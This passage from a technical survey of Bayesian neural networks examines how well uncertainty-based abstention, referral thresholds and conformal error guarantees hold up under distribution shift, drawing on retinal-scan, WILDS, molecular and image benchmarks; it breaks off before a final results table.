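Unconstrained weights, crude approximations and unsuitable priors can each leave a BNN confident about inputs it gets wrong. The most direct way to measure how often this happens is to let a model abstain on its most uncertain cases and count the errors among the rest. Several teams have done this on data unlike the training set, though they rarely included temperature in the experiment.

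### Scoring a system by the cases it keeps

An accuracy–referral curve plots a model's accuracy on the remaining test cases against the share referred, when the most uncertain cases are referred first. The curve rises if the uncertain cases contain more than their share of the errors.

Suppose a model reads ten familiar scans and ten scans from a new camera, and gets three wrong in each set. If we rank the answers in each set from most to least confident, the errors come 7th, 9th and 10th on the familiar scans, and 2nd, 5th and 9th on the new ones.

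| Scans referred | Accuracy on the rest, familiar scans | Accuracy on the rest, new camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% |
| 7 | 100% | 67% |

Without referral, the model is equally accurate on both sets. Referring half of the familiar scans removes every error from the remaining ones, but doing the same with scans from the new camera lowers accuracy, because the model had read four of the five referred scans correctly.

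The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over every possible number of answers:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}$$

The AURC is 0.079 for the familiar scans and 0.299 for the new ones. A random order would average 0.3, the overall error rate. A perfect order would score 0.065, because at full coverage the model must answer the three scans it gets wrong. Some papers subtract this minimum and report the excess AURC, which is 0.014 and 0.234 here. Others report the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better.

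### Retinal scans from another country

In 2019, Ovadia and others compared a small set of popular methods on shifted data. According to Seligmann and colleagues, deep ensembles did best and stochastic variational inference, the family that includes MFVI, did worst. The results on RETINA, a retinal benchmark by Band and colleagues, were less clear.

Medical experts had graded each scan from 0 (no disease) to 4. The models predicted whether the grade was 2 or higher, the point at which international guidelines recommend seeing an eye specialist. About one American scan in five is positive. In the country shift, models trained on American scans were tested on Indian ones. In the severity shift, Band and colleagues removed every scan with grade 3 or 4 from the training data, which left 33,545 scans, and then tested the models on 3,524 scans, all grade 3 or 4. Every patient in that test has the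 disease, so accuracy is the share of patients the model correctly identifies as positive.

All the models used the same 50-layer architecture. The comparison included one ordinary network, a deep ensemble of three networks, Monte Carlo dropout, MFVI and three other variational methods. Radial MFVI changes how MFVI draws its random weights. Function-space variational inference (FSVI) puts the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. The rank-1 method makes only a few vectors in each layer random. Band and colleagues built ensembles of three for each Bayesian method, so that the deep ensemble would not do better merely because it had more networks.

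The table gives accuracy in per cent when an expert takes none of the scans, the most uncertain 50%, or the most uncertain 70%. Uncertainty here is the total entropy of the averaged prediction.

| Method | American scans | Indian scans | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 88.6 / 95.9 / 96.5 | 86.2 / 87.6 / 85.4 | 74.4 / 93.2 / 98.6 |
| MFVI | 85.7 / 94.5 / 95.9 | 84.1 / 92.1 / 92.7 | 71.5 / 86.7 / 94.1 |
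| Radial MFVI | 74.2 / 81.8 / 83.8 | 71.8 / 81.5 / 85.9 | 52.0 / 59.3 / 63.9 |
| FSVI | 89.8 / 96.4 / 97.2 | 87.6 / 90.7 / 89.8 | 68.6 / 88.5 / 99.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 / 97.4 / 98.1 | 86.8 / 88.1 / 88.2 | 86.4 / 99.5 / 100.0 |
| Rank-1 | 87.7 / 95.3 / 96.4 | 86.2 / 91.4 / 89.5 | 67.5 / 82.6 / 92.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 / 97.2 / 97.9 | 87.5 / 92.4 / 90.1 | 74.5 / 89.8 / 97.0 |
| MFVI ensemble | 87.8 / 95.4 / 96.7 | 87.0 / 93.7 / 94.0 | 73.5 / 87.4 / 94.2 |
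| Radial MFVI ensemble | 74.2 / 83.4 / 85.9 | 69.0 / 79.8 / 86.7 | 54.4 / 58.0 / 60.6 |
| FSVI ensemble | 90.6 / 97.1 / 97.8 | 88.9 / 91.1 / 89.8 | 69.3 / 86.3 / 99.4 |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6 / 97.8 / 98.4 | 87.6 / 88.0 / 87.7 | 87.4 / 99.4 / 100.0 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.3 / 96.9 / 97.6 | 88.3 / 93.5 / 93.8 | 69.7 / 81.6 / 92.0 |

Referral worked for every method on American scans. Monte Carlo dropout was the best single model there, and the half of the scans it referred contained about 86% of its errors. On Indian scans, the half it referred contained only 55% of its errors, barely more than the 50% expected from random referral. At the same referral rate, the ordinary network also caught 55% of its own errors, the deep ensemble 70% and MFVI 75%.

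MFVI's uncertainty therefore identified its errors better than the deep ensemble's, but MFVI also made more errors, and the two were about equally accurate with half of the scans referred. MFVI was more accurate only at 70% referral. The ensembles of MFVI and rank-1 networks did better than either, with nearly 94% accuracy at both referral rates. Six of the twelve methods were less accurate at 70% referral than at 50%. At 70%, the ordinary network was slightly less accurate than with no referral, although that difference is within the variation between runs.

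### What other measures missed

Band and colleagues conclude that most methods failed on the Indian scans, and that referring scans by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. They base this on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a diseased scan gets a higher disease score than a healthy one. As referral increased from none to 70% of scans, AUC fell from 92.2% to 55.4% for the ordinary network and from 94.2% to 67.4% for the deep ensemble, but rose from 91.4% to 93.0% for MFVI.

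Accuracy and AUC can diverge like this because accuracy measures how many scans the model labels correctly, while AUC measures how well it ranks diseased scans above healthy ones. Suppose a model keeps 90 healthy scans and 10 diseased ones, and is equally sure that all 100 are healthy. Its accuracy is 90%, but its AUC is 50%, and it misses every diseased scan it keeps. The accuracy figures show that "no better than random" is too harsh for several of the methods, but the AUC figures show that accuracy can hide which patients the remaining errors affect.

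Without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian scans than on the American ones, and nearly all exceeded the British health service's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A hospital that checked only these results would have had reason to think the models performed well despite the change of country.

Calibration did not predict how much referral improved accuracy, either. On the Indian scans, MFVI and the ordinary network both had an ECE of 0.13. Referring half the scans raised MFVI's accuracy by 8 percentage points and the ordinary network's by 1.4.

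The methods' ranking changed again with severe disease. Monte Carlo dropout, which had gained little from referral on the Indian scans, missed about 9 of the 1,762 patients it kept at 50% referral. The deep ensemble missed about 180 and the ordinary network about 120. MFVI missed about 230, and Band and colleagues found that it gave low uncertainty to many of its wrong answers. Confidently labeling a severe case "healthy" is the worst error in this test, because no expert would see the scan.

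RETINA gives no general ranking of Bayesian methods, deep ensembles and single networks. A Bayesian method did best in each of the three tests, but it was not the same one each time, and nobody could have picked the right one from the American scans alone. A little data from the new setting helps. Band and colleagues set aside 733 Indian scans and used them, together with American ones, to choose training settings by the area under the accuracy–referral curve. The models never trained on the 733 Indian scans, but their accuracy and ranking of errors on the other Indian scans improved substantially.

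The MFVI posteriors in RETINA were tempered, because Band and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL term. They don't list that weight among the settings they tuned, and they report no comparison across temperatures. The most useful uncertainty on the Indian scans thus came from a tempered method, but we can't tell from this experiment whether tempering helped.

### Six datasets with realistic shifts

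Seligmann and colleagues covered far more kinds of data, using six datasets from the WILDS collection. Most of their scores come from the group, region or user on which a model does worst or nearly worst.

| Dataset | Task | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Worse of urban and rural areas |
| iWildCam | Identify 182 animal species | New camera locations |
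| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Different years, worst region |
| RxRx1 | Identify 1,139 genetic treatments from images of cells | New experimental batches |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile |

Their main measure for classifiers is the signed version of ECE, which drops the absolute value:

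$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\big(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big)$$

With the signs kept, the sum over bins equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 85% has an sECE of −0.15. Opposite errors can cancel, but in these experiments the signed and unsigned errors were usually about the same size because most models erred in one direction on nearly all their predictions.

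On the image datasets, methods that describe a single peak of the posterior were mostly overconfident. MFVI was better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout on iWildCam and FMoW but not on RxRx1, where it was also much less accurate. The Laplace approximation was the best calibrated single-peak method on iWildCam and overconfident on the other two classification tasks. A particle method that pushes several networks apart in parameter space behaved almost exactly like one ordinary network, probably because pushing them apart moved them away from good pretrained weights.

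Ensembling helped much more reliably. An ensemble of Bayesian approximations was more accurate than a single one on all four image datasets and almost always less overconfident. Most of that gain came from having several networks, since making each member Bayesian added only a little to an ordinary deep ensemble. The lower confidence didn't always improve calibration, because ensembles of models that were already fairly well calibrated tended to become underconfident.

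None of these results measures abstention, and the main text doesn't mention tempering.

### Fine-tuned language models

The results differed on the two text datasets, where Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles there were no more accurate than single models and, with one exception, no better calibrated.

Ensembling may have failed because all the members start from the same pretrained weights and settle at the same peak, so averaging them adds nothing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the image classifiers also started from shared pretrained weights, with only their last layers initialised differently, and ensembling them worked well. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

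MFVI on the last layer was among the most accurate methods on both text datasets, and clearly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. But its confidence was no better calibrated, and on the Amazon reviews it was significantly more overconfident. Choosing a method by accuracy would therefore have produced a more overconfident model. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through, was the least confident method on both datasets and became underconfident on Amazon. These results come from DistilBERT, which is tiny compared with today's language models, so they are weak evidence about those models.

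### Referral gets worse as the shift grows

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) followed the whole accuracy curve as the shift increased and compared each curve with the best one possible at the same overall accuracy. It used CIFAR-10 images with five levels of corruption, and cancer slides from a hospital system outside the training data. As the shift grew, the models lost accuracy and the gap between the curves widened, which means the models also became worse at identifying which answers were wrong. The hospital result needs some caution because Seligmann and colleagues found that batch normalisation caused much of the accuracy loss on the same cancer dataset.

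*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same trend for large pretrained models for satellite images. On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. This gain shrank to zero as clouds, blur and other distortions became more severe, and abstaining lowered the accuracy of the most overconfident models. Excess AURC rose from 0.038 on clean data to 0.187. Both studies examine classifier confidence in general, not the effect of a posterior's temperature.

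A single network can be hard to outperform when the data have not shifted. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, benchmarked models that could abstain on ImageNet. One ordinary network was highly competitive, and two methods designed to express uncertainty did worse. The same network was clearly worse than a deep ensemble at recognising images of an entirely unfamiliar kind. A benchmark on familiar images may therefore give little reason to use an ensemble, even if it would be useful later.

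### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task

Many papers on BNNs test detection of unfamiliar inputs instead of abstention. They mix familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones from another dataset. The score is again an AUC, here the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets higher uncertainty than a random familiar one.

The HMC networks that lost a lot of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were slightly better than a deep ensemble at identifying errors on shifted data. Their posterior was not tempered, and the test used confidence in the top class as the measure of uncertainty.

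| Detector | CIFAR-100 images | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The last two methods are designed only to detect unfamiliar inputs. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters each input before computing the confidence, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of each known class. HMC did about as well as ODIN on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images. It did much worse than both methods on house numbers, which should be easier to distinguish from animals and vehicles. When a house number was paired with a familiar photograph, HMC assigned higher confidence to the house number in about one pair in eight, compared with about one in a hundred for the Mahalanobis method.

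D'Angelo and Henning object that when researchers use such tests to show that a new approximation detects unfamiliar inputs well, readers may infer that the exact posterior would too. The HMC scores suggest that the exact posterior is a reasonable but not outstanding detector.

Bayesian methods may have a larger advantage when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian detection scores beat the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. They did not compare temperatures.

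Good detection of shifted data doesn't guarantee good referral, as RETINA shows. In the severity shift, the radial MFVI ensemble was the best at telling severe scans from milder ones, with a detection AUC of 80%. But it was also one of the two worst methods at diagnosing the severe scans, and when it referred 70% of patients, it still missed 39% of those it kept. Monte Carlo dropout had a detection AUC of only 35%, so it was usually more certain about severe scans than mild ones. That was mostly appropriate, since severe disease is often easier to see, and dropout's referrals were the best.

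On the Indian scans, most of the detection scores were below 50%. The models were usually more certain about these unfamiliar scans than about American ones, even though most models made more errors on them. A referral threshold chosen on American scans would therefore send a smaller share of the Indian scans to an expert. The accuracy table doesn't show this because it fixes the share referred in advance.

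### Abstaining on variable labels or on novel molecules

A prediction may be uncertain because the input is novel or because labels vary a lot among familiar inputs like it. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tried to separate these two causes in drug discovery. One model predicted lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), and another predicted whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier. The test molecules had core structures (scaffolds) that never appeared in training.

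For every test molecule, the study computed novelty, which is the molecule's dissimilarity to the closest training molecule, and local label variance, which is how much the labels of its ten most similar training molecules differ. It then calculated rank correlations between these quantities, the abstention score and the actual errors.

| Rank correlation | Lipophilicity | Blood–brain barrier |
|---|---|---|
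| Abstention score and novelty | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Abstention score and label variance | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Score and novelty, with label variance held fixed | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Actual error and novelty | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Actual error and label variance | 0.16 | 0.26 |

In both tasks the models abstained mainly where labels varied, and novelty alone had little influence. This was sensible for the blood–brain barrier task, where errors also correlated with label variance. In the lipophilicity task, errors correlated more strongly with novelty, so the abstention score gave novelty too little weight.

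Srivastava and Kassetty stress that label variance is not the same as noisy measurement. Similar molecules can have genuinely different properties, and a novel molecule tends to have less similar neighbours, whose labels vary more. The study therefore can't cleanly separate noise from novelty.

Another experiment covered a practical case in which a chemist can test only 15% of the molecules and wants those with high lipophilicity. Choosing molecules by the model's prediction alone gave a success rate of 61.5%. Discarding the most uncertain fifth before choosing lowered this to 59.1%, because some of the discarded molecules were good candidates.

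The models were collections of decision trees, not neural networks, so they had no posterior over weights to temper. A BNN that abstains on total uncertainty could still behave similarly, because that total includes aleatoric uncertainty. Cooling might strengthen this behavior, because it removes disagreement, the part of the total most likely to respond to unfamiliar inputs. No experiment described here has tested this.

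### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined whether Bayesian uncertainty exposes images that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. Earlier papers had claimed that BNNs naturally resist such attacks. Feng and colleagues traced the claims they re-examined to mistakes in the experiments, and the apparent resistance disappeared once they corrected those mistakes.

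Feng and colleagues tested HMC and three approximate methods on standard image datasets. Abstention worked very well on clean images and on images with random noise about as large as the changes made by the attacks. Against strong attacks, it largely failed for every method. For most of them it was worse than random, because they assigned less uncertainty to the attacked images than to the clean ones, so the system sent its correct answers to the expert and kept its errors. HMC failed least badly, but Feng and colleagues could run it only on a small network. They do not describe tempering the posteriors.

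A system can pass every safety test that uses blurred and noisy images and still give no warning when someone tries to deceive it, for example in an insurance claim.

### Temperature and abstention, tested separately

Some studies have varied the temperature and others have measured what happens after referral, but no known study has done both on shifted data.

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) came fairly close to testing abstention on shifted data in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. They sampled posteriors at a range of temperatures under several priors, and scored calibration on rotated digits and detection of images from another dataset. In fully connected networks, heavier-tailed priors clearly improved accuracy. However, these priors worsened calibration and hardly changed detection when the training set was MNIST, and improved calibration but worsened detection when it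 was FashionMNIST. A change that improves test accuracy may therefore do nothing for the measures closest to abstention, or even harm them.

Two other papers used a sharpened posterior for detection. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) found that narrowing a Laplace approximation, which is similar to cooling, improved its detection of unfamiliar images. Predicting with a linear approximation of the network worked even better, which suggests that the original problem was in how the method turned weights into predictions. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021) tempered the likelihood of its baseline BNN to $T = 0.1$. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the baseline had detection scores between 0.89 and 0.94 on textures and artificial patterns, but the paper gives no result for the same network at $T = 1$.

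The table sets these experiments beside those from earlier sections. Cheng and colleagues ran the one in its first row.

| Experiment | Temperatures | Test data | What it scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven approximate methods | 1 down to $10^{-7}$ | Familiar images | Accuracy, log-likelihood, ECE, Brier score |
| HMC on corrupted images | 1 down to 0.001 | Corrupted images | Accuracy, log-likelihood, ECE |
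| MFVI in linear regression | Below and above 1 | Familiar and shifted data | Log-likelihood, distance from the exact posterior |
| Sampling under several priors | Below and above 1 | Familiar, rotated and unfamiliar images | Error, log-likelihood, calibration, detection |
| RETINA | No comparison | Indian and severe scans | Accuracy and AUC after referral |

RETINA allows a rough guess about what cooling would do. In its version of MFVI, the KL term depends only on the spread of the weights, not their average values. This term keeps the weights spread out, so as its coefficient falls towards zero, the method approaches a single network. The rows for MFVI and for one ordinary network are therefore something like two ends of a temperature scale, although the two also differ in how they were trained.

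MFVI was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the single network with half of the Indian scans referred, but 6.5 points less accurate on severe disease, where results varied a lot between runs. If this comparison is a fair guide, strong cooling would make referral less useful for a change of country and more useful for a change in severity, so a hospital would need to know which shift to expect before choosing a temperature.

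The code for RETINA is public, so someone could check this by training MFVI with several KL weights and plotting an accuracy–referral curve for each.

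## Choosing a threshold and proving a limit on errors

The referral experiments fixed in advance the share of cases sent to an expert. But a clinic has to set a threshold before patients arrive, and premise 4 requires that threshold to keep errors among answered cases below a target. The clinic can trust the network's probabilities and derive the threshold from how bad each outcome would be, or it can use the probabilities only to rank cases and set the threshold by measuring errors on labelled cases.

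### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs $L$ and an abstention costs $c$. If the system's answer to input $x$ is wrong with probability $e(x)$, answering costs $L\,e(x)$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

$$e(x) > \frac{c}{L}$$

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. It minimizes expected loss because it chooses the option with the lower expected loss in every case. The earlier clinic's 5% cut-off is this rule with $c/L = 1/20$.

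Many organisations can't say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, and would rather cap the error rate or require a minimum share of answers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all these goals lead to the same kind of rule and differ only in the cut-off for the error probability. The system gives its best answer when the error probability is below the cut-off, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random between the two when it is exactly at the cut-off.

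The proofs use the true probability of each label given the input. A real system uses its own estimate instead, so the quality of its decisions depends on that estimate, but the estimate doesn't need to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and an abstention cost of 0.2. The rule answers if the more likely class has a probability above 0.8, so it makes the same decision whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

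Cooling a posterior therefore matters for Chow's rule only when it moves a case across the cut-off, as it did with input B in the earlier two-network example. Suppose a referral costs 1 unit and an error costs 20, and cooling raises the confidence on some group of scans from 0.92 to 0.97, so the clinic starts to answer them instead of referring them. If the network is right on 98% of these scans, each answer costs $0.02 \times 20 = 0.4$ on average, which is less than a referral. If it is right on only 90%, each answer costs 2 on average, twice as much as a referral, but the clinic calculates 0.6 from the stated confidence and expects a saving.

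### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

The alternative is to count mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that takes a trained network, any confidence score, a target error rate $r^*$ and a permitted chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails:

1. Collect $m$ labelled cases that played no part in training, and sort them by confidence.
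2. Try the confidence of the middle case as the threshold. Count the cases that the system would answer, $n$, and its errors among them, $k$.
3. Calculate an upper limit $b$ on the true error rate among answered cases.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold, which answers more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the remaining range, for about $\log_2 m$ rounds in total, and report the final threshold with its limit.

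The limit in step 3 is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers if the true error rate is $b$. This probability would be lower if the true rate were higher than $b$.

With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, or $n = \ln\delta/\ln(1-b)$. To certify an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the clinic needs $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99 = 298.1$ cases, so 299. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Only answered cases count, so a system that answers half of its scans needs about 6,000 labelled scans for the 0.1% limit. For the 1% limit, one error raises the requirement from 299 answered cases to 473, and two raise it to 628.

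These figures apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best may pick one that did well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds. With 5,000 labelled cases there are 13 rounds, and the number of error-free answers needed for the 1% limit rises from 299 to 554.

*Learn then Test* (2021) generalises the idea by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the risk is too high. After correcting for multiple tests, the clinic may use any threshold for which it can reject that hypothesis. One version tests the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strict to permissive, and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full $\delta$. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that this version doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as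 the threshold rises. However, an unlucky first test ends the search, even if later thresholds would have passed.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set thresholds for a network with 93.5% accuracy, and tested them on 5,000 others. With a target error rate of 1%, the network classified 79% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it classified 96% and misclassified 4.9% of those.

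The paper reports these limits with 99.9% confidence, which seems too high. For the 1% target, the network answered about 3,910 of the images used to set the threshold and got about 31 wrong. With those counts, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.3%, even without the correction for several thresholds, but the paper reports 0.99%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, the network would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, while 99.9% confidence requires that chance to be no more than 0.1%. The method is still sound, and the test errors stayed within the reported limits, but anyone who copies it would need to recalculate the limit.

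### The bound does not depend on the score

Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the confidence score, which could come from an exact posterior, a cold posterior, a single network or a random number generator. Their calculation requires only that the labelled cases and the future cases be independent draws from the same population.

A score that ranks errors better lets the system answer more cases within the same limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's top probability with the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. The two scores performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, when the network answered 60% of images, its error rate was 10% using the top probability and more than 20% using dropout. Either score could support a valid limit, but a system using dropout would have to abstain far more often to meet a strict one. If a score doesn't rank errors at all, a system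 whose overall error rate is above the target will usually answer nothing.

The same is true of tempering. One temperature might let a clinic use the model's answers on half of its scans within a 1% error limit, and another on only a fifth, but the limit would be valid in both cases. It would hold whether or not the tempered posterior is calibrated or expresses a rational belief. Premise 4 can therefore be true on familiar data even if premises 1 and 2 are false.

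But the clinic should tune the temperature on separate data from the cases it uses to certify the threshold. If it tries nine temperatures on the same 5,000 cases, it has to correct for up to $9 \times 13 = 117$ combinations and needs 772 error-free answers instead of 554.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods also use labelled cases to set limits, but their usual guarantee is an average. Suppose $\ell_i(\tau)$ is the loss on labelled case $i$ at threshold $\tau$, always between 0 and 1. Conformal risk control chooses the lowest threshold for which

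$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tau) + 1\Big] \leq \alpha$$

The extra 1 is there because we assume the next, unlabelled case has the worst possible loss. The expected loss on that case is then at most $\alpha$ if the case is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of all the cases is equally likely, and if the loss never increases as the threshold rises.

A natural loss is 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. It meets the second condition, but controlling it limits errors as a share of all cases, not of answered cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) stresses this difference. With 999 labelled cases and $\alpha = 0.02$, the rule permits up to 19 wrong answers. If the system answers only 100 of those cases, up to 19% of its answers could be wrong.

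Selective risk itself breaks the second condition, because a higher threshold can remove correct answers and leave the errors. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that its guarantee can fail for losses of this kind. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, repairs it for abstention with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and $\alpha$ for an abstention. The average of this loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the error rate among answered cases is at most $\alpha$. The repaired guarantee is

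$$\text{selective risk} \leq \alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

$K$ is the most places the threshold can move along the sorted list when one case is removed. With $\alpha = 0.05$, 999 labelled cases and an average $K$ of 5, the limit is about 6%, so a clinic that wants a 5% limit has to set $\alpha$ below 0.05.

In this method, unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's, the score affects the limit as well as the number of answers. $K$ is small when the score ranks errors well, but it can be large when the error rate stays close to $\alpha$ over a long stretch of the list. A temperature that worsens the ranking could therefore loosen the limit. Angelopoulos suggests estimating the average $K$ by resampling the data, which makes the limit an estimate too. For any bounded loss and $m$ candidate thresholds, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that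 the excess over $\alpha$ is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, so using many labelled cases and few thresholds also keeps the excess small.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these guarantees average over the labelled data as well as the new case. If many clinics each drew their own labelled sample, half could have a 2% error rate and half 8%, and a 5% guarantee would still hold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit instead applies to each clinic's own threshold, and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample that clinic drew.

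### Why the limit fails when the data change

Suppose the clinic collects its 299 error-free answers with the old camera and then installs a new one. The new scans don't come from the population that the 299 represent, so the binomial calculation no longer applies to them.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) ran an early test of this on realistic image data in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They used ten methods to predict quantities such as the volume of a heart chamber, each with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The methods were well calibrated without a shift, but all of them, including the conformal ones, were highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. Letting the models abstain on images that produced unusual features inside the network helped, but not enough to eliminate the overconfidence.

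Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) extended this work to engineering data and increasing degrees of shift in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They compared twelve methods on seven datasets, with intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the conformal intervals did so at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always give an interval. No method was consistently better than the others.

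Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on familiar data only. Improvements on that data predicted improvements under mild shifts but not under hard ones, where the rank correlation was 0.04. They didn't report on posterior temperature, but people also tune it on familiar data, and in linear experiments Odgers and colleagues found a specific reason why its best value changes.

### Reweighting the old cases

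A clinic may know that its patients have changed but not how the errors have. Importance weighting gives each old case the weight $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, which is how much more common such inputs are now. The estimated selective risk becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{answered and wrong}} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i\ \text{answered}} w(x_i)}$$

Suppose the system answered 900 labelled scans from adults and 100 from children, making 9 errors on the adults' scans and 6 on the children's. Its overall error rate is 1.5%. At a new site, half of the answered scans will come from children. Reweighting the labelled scans to match that mix gives each adult's scan a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each child's scan a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, which raises the estimated error rate to 3.5%. The estimate is also much less certain, because the 100 children's scans now carry half the total weight.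 The effective sample size, commonly calculated as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is each scan's weight, falls from 1,000 to 360.

This method assumes that the relation between scans and diagnoses hasn't changed, that the old data contain every kind of new input, and that the weights are right. Under those assumptions, *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) proves a limit on the expected loss. It gives each new case a weighted score, called an e-value, whose product with the loss averages at most 1 in the new population. If the system answers only when this score is at least $1/\alpha$, the expected loss from its answers, averaged over all cases, is at most $\alpha$.

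Unknown weights are a serious problem for a clinic that also needs a minimum share of cases answered. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that either certify both an error limit and that minimum share, or refuse to certify anything. They prove that if we know only an upper bound on the weights, no amount of data lets a system certify both reliably in general. The system needs the exact weights or some structure, such as patient groups fixed in advance, within which the mix of inputs stays the same.

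In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' method certified a threshold in 583 when given the weights, but in only 8 when it estimated them within such groups. Neither version violated a limit. A simpler rule without a formal guarantee had statistically significant violations in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method did not certify any threshold.

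Reweighting also made Lawal and colleagues' intervals more reliable by making the system abstain. Under hard shifts, it gave no interval for 85% of cases on average. It abstained because too few old cases resembled the new ones, so knowing the exact weights didn't reduce the abstentions. On the concrete dataset, the few intervals it gave contained the true value only 67% of the time.

### Labelling new cases and watching for change

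The most dependable remedy is to label a random sample of new cases and set the threshold again. Srivastava and Kassetty tested this on their lipophilicity predictions, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On the same test molecules, which had new scaffolds, the same model's intervals contained the true value 84.1% of the time when calibrated on familiar scaffolds and 90.4% when calibrated on new ones. Srivastava and Kassetty also note that their conformal step widens every interval by the same amount, so it doesn't change which cases the model would abstain on first.

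The new sample has to be as large as the first, and the new limit holds only until the next change. If the system answers 60% of the new camera's scans, the clinic needs about 500 labelled scans to get 299 answers. Until it has those scans, it needs some other way to diagnose patients.

A clinic can monitor its inputs or predictions for that change without labels, but an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that errors have increased. Labels from a random sample of recent cases give more direct evidence. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses such samples to calculate an upper limit on the current selective risk that remains valid however often one checks it. This requires someone to keep labelling cases, including some that the system answered with high confidence.

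### Counting broken limits

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted how often certified limits fail in practice. They used two small language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that choose from a list of options, such as where to route a customer's message. They fine-tuned each model three times and tested each version in nine environments that differed from the calibration data, for 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered cases, certified with 90% confidence by the fixed-order version of *Learn then Test*. The calibration data included two kinds of shifted task that did not appear in the tests.

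The table gives the average share of cases answered and the number of tests, out of 27, in which the error rate exceeded 10%.

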